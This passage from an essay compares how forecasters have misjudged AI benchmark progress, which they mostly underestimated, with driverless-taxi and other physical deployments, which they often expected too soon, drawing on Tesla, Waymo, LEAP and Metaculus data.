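| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 53.8% | 38.3% |

On the five benchmarks scored in percentages, forecasts averaged 61% and results averaged 63%, though single forecasts missed by up to 20 points. Some people overestimated SWE-bench Verified because they had seen earlier benchmarks approach their maximum very quickly once scores began to climb, and they may have given those surprises too much weight.

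The choice of threshold can also make forecasters look too hopeful or too cautious, much as the choice of deadlines did for Tesla. A Manifold market on whether an AI would pass 30% on FrontierMath before 2026 settled Yes eleven months early, while another on passing 80% in 2025 settled No. In a list of contracts with high thresholds, most would settle No, however quickly the models were improving.

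In 2026 some forecasts were too low again. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in its continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR wrote that their January predictions for the whole year already looked much too conservative by early March.

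The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 (*Wave 2*, 2025). Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to another, on the equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026.

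Some of the panel may have given low forecasts because they were mistakenly predicting the award of the prize instead of the solution. Several people noted that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication, which makes an early award nearly impossible but does not delay the solution. A Metaculus question that does require publication in a peer-reviewed journal had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

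But progress was not always fast. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 37% chance that the official FrontierMath Open Problems index would show two or more problems solved by AI on May 1, 2026, and it showed one or none.

### Why a high score can come before a driverless taxi

The two kinds of question differ in ways that would make the same forecaster too cautious about one and too hopeful about the other.

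| | Benchmark record | Unsupervised taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A high average score | Very rare serious failures |
| Who controls the date | Any laboratory with a good enough model | The company named in the contract |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Mostly computing time | Possible injuries and loss of permission to operate |
| Permission | Rarely needed | A permit in some states |
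| Hardware | Computers the laboratory already uses | Cars and support staff in each city |
| Announced deadline | Unusual | Usual for Tesla |

A model can set a record on MATH while failing half the problems. The METR measure is stricter but still allows one failure in five attempts. A taxi that failed one trip in five would be useless, and passengers can't easily notice the rare failures that matter most.

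Having many competitors also makes an early benchmark record more likely. Suppose five laboratories each have a 20% chance of passing some score this year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This is somewhat too high because real laboratories copy one another's methods, but a forecaster who thinks only about a typical laboratory will still guess too low. Now suppose one taxi company must finish its software, get a permit and prepare its cars, with an 80% chance of completing each step in time. The probability that it completes all three is 0.8³, or 51%, so a forecaster who looks only at the software will guess too high.

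Retries also contributed to the underestimates, but they can't explain all of them. A laboratory can rerun the MATH benchmark whenever it has a better model. The mathematical olympiad is held only once a year, with new problems and a time limit, yet the tournament's forecasters still put the chance of a model winning gold far too low.

Announced dates may also help explain why the errors ran in opposite directions. Tesla traders always had an early date from Musk to start from, and ignoring it would have helped them. Benchmark forecasters usually had only the current score, and a participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected that Hypermind's display of that score led uninformed forecasters to lower their forecasts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In at least one case, a company's date was better than the forecast. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company was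 close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". LEAP reports that people who gave low forecasts generally ignored or dismissed this statement. A rival company published a solution about two months after the end of that period.

Reeves applied different standards to the two technologies in an AGI Friday post from April 2025. He reported that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had mastered his personal test of geometric reasoning, and challenged readers to find a spatial question it would get wrong. Six months earlier, he had seen failures on such questions as central to the case that human-level AI was far away. In the same post, he predicted that there would be no level 4 Teslas in Austin that summer.

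He accepted that Tesla's software had improved. He thought it often completed whole trips without help, but that this was "a world away" from what a taxi with an empty driver's seat would need. That judgment held up well, since Tesla kept employees in its taxis throughout the summer. He also noted that language models sometimes still failed in ways no human would. On his geometry test, a rare failure of that kind would have made a model miss one question. The geometry result is weaker evidence about forecasting, because he wrote and graded the test himself and had not predicted beforehand when a model would pass it.

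### Deployment in general, or one carmaker?

Forecasters may simply misjudge AI, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. The best support for this comes from Prieto (2023), who analysed 69 resolved questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* and found no bias towards fast or slow progress when pooled across all of them.

But the errors differed by category. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, though that error could have been chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was probably not chance, so "no single direction" is true of the pooled result but describes the errors poorly. Prieto warns that some of the other measures are poor indicators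 of AI progress. Many of the supercomputers in the computing questions, for instance, run scientific simulations.

A broader reading is that people underestimate what AI can do but expect it to be put to use sooner than it is. The 2022 tournament supports the second part, because many of the same forecasters were also too optimistic about two climate technologies unrelated to Tesla. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

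AI revenue is the strongest evidence against that reading. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct one over the year would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The respondents greatly underestimated revenue even though they were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

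Revenue measures use, so people don't overrate every kind of deployment. A customer can start paying for a chatbot in minutes, on a computer they already own, and can tolerate some mistakes. Robotaxis and carbon-capture plants need equipment in particular places, and often permission as well. Forecasters may be too early mainly about technologies with these physical requirements. The evidence for this is still thin, since it comes from a few climate questions and a few events in driverless cars.

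The third interpretation is that the markets' record on robotaxis mostly reflects Tesla. Traders were most clearly wrong on contracts that depended on when Tesla would remove its supervisors, while forecasts about Waymo were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. But other companies also promised driverless cars too early in the 2010s, and unpaid forecasters were too optimistic about a General Motors test in New York. On present evidence, Tesla probably accounts for much of the size of the recent market error, but forecasts for several physical technologies have also been too optimistic.

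Contracts on other companies' first unsupervised services would help separate these explanations, especially where a company has announced a date. If traders also expected those launches too soon, Tesla would be a poor explanation for the error. Contracts on humanoid robots would be another useful test if they covered several manufacturers and not just Tesla's Optimus.

Job forecasts can also separate the readings, but not for several years. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders predict overall unemployment of at least 10–20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If those leaders are right, experts will have underrated a real-world effect of AI, which the capability-and-deployment reading does not predict. Slow job growth would fit that reading better, but it would be hard to tell whether AI had spread slowly or quickly without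 replacing many workers.

The same panel's median expert expects driverless taxis from all companies, not just Tesla, to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* thought 7% by 2027 was too high. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another.

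Waymo was giving between 100,000 and 200,000 rides a week in late 2024, and about 580,000 by the spring of 2026. If the total number of ride-hailing trips stayed the same, its share had risen to between 0.8% and 1.6%. Driverless rides would then have to roughly double every year to reach the 20% that the experts forecast for the end of 2030. Waymo was growing faster than that until the spring of 2026, so the forecast is not absurd. But if its more recent slowdown in California continues and spreads, the forecast will have been far too early.
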